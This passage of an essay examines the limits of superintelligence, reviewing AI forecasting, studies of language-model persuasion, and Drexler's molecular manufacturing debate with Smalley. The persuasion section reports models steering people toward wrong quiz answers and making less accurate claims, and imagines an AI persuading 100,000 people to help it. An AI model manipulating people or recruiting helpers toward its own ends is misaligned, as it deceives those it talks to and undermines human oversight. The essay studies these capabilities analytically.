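He regards these as rough guesses, and puts the chance that AI will far surpass the best people at about 70 per cent. Even so, his most optimistic figure is a modest improvement on a single question. Such improvements could be very valuable over thousands of decisions, but they would not amount to knowing the future.

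These figures therefore do not refute the prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained forecasters, though the gap between the two is small. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, counts their predictions about forecasting and persuasion among those that events have refuted or soon will. Whether or not AI comes to outperform trained forecasters, intelligence alone would not reveal a decision a president has not yet made, or facts that only a few people know and have never written down.

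### How persuasive can a machine be?

Experiments have already shown that machines can be more persuasive than many people. In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues reported an experiment in which 900 people debated a topic online with either a person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, its odds of moving the participant towards its side were 81 per cent higher than a human opponent's. Without it, GPT-4 did about as well as people.

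A much larger study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, also from 2025, tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model. The researchers estimated that a system optimised for persuasion moved people by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points if they had disagreed at first. Special training made some models up to 50% more persuasive. Larger models were also more persuasive, but each tenfold increase in the computation used for training added only about 1.6 points.

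If that trend continued, another 16 points would require about 10^10 times as much computation. This suggests diminishing returns but does not establish a limit, because training methods made more difference than model size and may keep improving. The most persuasive models tended to fill their messages with factual claims, and those claims were less accurate. A persuader limited to true claims may therefore run out of good evidence, however intelligent it is.

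In most of these conversations, participants lost nothing by changing their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor make this criticism of earlier tests in which models tried to change people's beliefs or persuade them to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. In 2025, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues came closer to testing whether people can be persuaded against their own interests. They paid people for correct quiz answers and paid human persuaders to steer them towards particular answers. When the suggested answer was wrong, people followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 46 per cent of the time and the human persuaders about 35 per cent.

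This result is only weak evidence against the prediction that AI will not outperform people at persuasion, because the stakes were small and the human persuaders were not professionals. It was also reasonable for participants to listen to someone who might know the answer, whereas few people would willingly give their savings to a stranger. Fraudsters do persuade some people to do that, but this does not show that anyone could persuade everyone.

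The available evidence therefore shows that machines able to change many opinions by a moderate amount are technologically possible. A superintelligence that could talk anyone into anything is possible only in the epistemic sense, meaning that nobody has ruled it out. The models in these experiments are now old, and newer ones may do better. But a persuader also needs people's attention and trust, and the participants had already agreed to have a conversation.

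Even if there is a limit on how far a machine can move any one person, its total influence can grow with the number of people it talks to. If it talked to 100 million people and persuaded only one in a thousand to help it, it would have 100,000 helpers.

### Building machines atom by atom

Many accounts of what a superintelligence could do include nanotechnology. In 1981 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed machines that would build objects by guiding reactive molecules into exact positions, an approach he now calls atomically precise manufacturing. His *Engines of Creation* (1986) described how such machines might transform the world, and *Nanosystems* (1992) set out the engineering in much more detail. Existing nanotechnology is different. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* excludes carbon nanotubes and shapes folded from DNA, for example, because they do not let people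 program the manufacture of large objects.

Drexler argues for such machines by a method he calls exploratory engineering. In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*, he describes it as exploring "the timeless implications of known physical law". The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Take physical laws and properties of materials that scientists already know well.
2. Design a machine whose working depends only on these.
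3. Leave wide safety margins wherever something is uncertain.
4. If the machine still works on paper, conclude that such a machine is physically possible, even if no existing factory could make it.

Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) gives the example of space rockets. Early in the twentieth century nobody could build a large one, but engineers understood rocket propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of big aluminium structures. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had published the main equation in 1903. A rocket that burns fuel until its mass falls from m₀ to m₁, and expels its exhaust at speed u, gains a speed of

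Δv = u × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Reaching orbit takes a change in speed of about 9 km a second, including losses. With an exhaust speed of 3 km a second, the ratio of initial to final mass, m₀/m₁, has to be e³, or about 20, so fuel must make up 95 per cent of the rocket's mass at launch. A single-stage rocket like that is very hard to build, but if two stages each provide half the speed, each needs a ratio of only about 4.5. Engineers could therefore know decades before the first satellite, in 1957, that orbital flight was possible.

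Drexler's method can show that something is physically possible without showing that it is technologically possible, but it is only as reliable as the knowledge it starts from. Engineers had already burned rocket fuels and made metal tanks, whereas chemists had almost no experience with the reactions that Drexler's machines would need.

### Smalley's objections

The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that Drexler's machines were physically impossible. To control a chemical reaction, a machine would have to hold every atom near the reaction, and the many "fingers" it needed would be too fat to fit into the space. The fingers would also be sticky, because atoms would bond to them and not come off.

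Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduced four letters in which the two men argued about whether such machines are possible. Smalley had objected that an assembler would need fingers to control each atom. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours and need no separate control. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes also do precise chemistry without fingers. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, call ribosomes, which assemble proteins in living cells by following genetic instructions, the best-known biological example of this kind of machinery.

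Smalley then asked what kind of chemistry the machines would use. Enzymes and ribosomes work in water, so they cannot make steel or a crystal of silicon. If the machines worked without water, he wrote, they would need a vast area of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". Drexler answered that the machines would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and arms would bring molecules together in a dry environment and prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping other molecules apart.

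Smalley still objected, comparing Drexler's idea to making a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He accepted that a robot arm could cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one, because the atoms have to follow a particular path through a great many possible arrangements. He thought very few reactions would work reliably.

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since an objection to one design does not rule out others. Smalley's question about chemistry was harder to answer. Ribosomes prove that programmable molecular construction is possible with a limited set of building blocks in water, but not that a dry machine could make diamond or computer chips. Drexler needed to show that enough reliable reactions exist, but his letters mostly referred readers to *Nanosystems* for the details.

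### What has happened to Drexler's proposal

Researchers have since supplied some of the missing evidence. In 2003 a group in Osaka used the tip of a microscope to remove a single silicon atom from a surface and put one back by mechanical force alone. In 2008 Freitas and Merkle published calculations for a set of nine molecular tools that could, in theory, build diamond and make more copies of themselves. These results suggest that Smalley was too pessimistic about reactions without water. But they are a long way from a factory. Drexler described a device that moves molecules at 10 cm a second with one every nanometre, which would complete

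(0.1 m/s) / (10^−9 m) = 10^8 reactions a second

Nobody has built anything like it. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015), Drexler did not expect these factories within ten years, though he thought a well-organised project might manage it. Some critics had taken him to claim that they could make every possible object, which he denied. According to the encyclopedia article *Molecular assembler*, a US National Research Council committee concluded in 2006 that people could calculate how well such systems might perform but could not predict it with confidence. The committee recommended experiments. The physicist Richard Jones argues in Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* that softer and more biological kinds of nanotechnology may matter sooner.

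The evidence makes it fairly likely that some version of Drexler's factory is physically possible, although nobody has shown this as conclusively as a working example would. It is not technologically possible today, which raises the question of whether a superintelligence could make it so just by thinking.

*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that a superintelligence could not design working nanobots on the first try. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time because its parts are well understood and behave predictably. Nobody has such parts for nanomachines, so a designer would have to make and test them. Even if we know the relevant laws of physics, a superintelligence probably could not replace this testing with exact simulation, because simulating n quantum particles exactly, each with just two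 possible states, generally takes 2^n numbers. For 300 particles that is about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Approximations can take far less computation, and a quantum computer would not have to store all those numbers. A clever designer could also choose stiff, simple parts whose behaviour is easy to calculate, as Drexler tried to do. A superintelligence might therefore need many fewer experiments than we would, but it would probably still need some.

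It would also have to make the first machine with tools that already exist. Drexler's route starts with molecules that assemble themselves in water into simple printers. These build better machines, which eventually build the dry factories. A superintelligence could plan the stages and might find a shorter route, but each stage would still need laboratories, materials and time for chemical reactions to finish.
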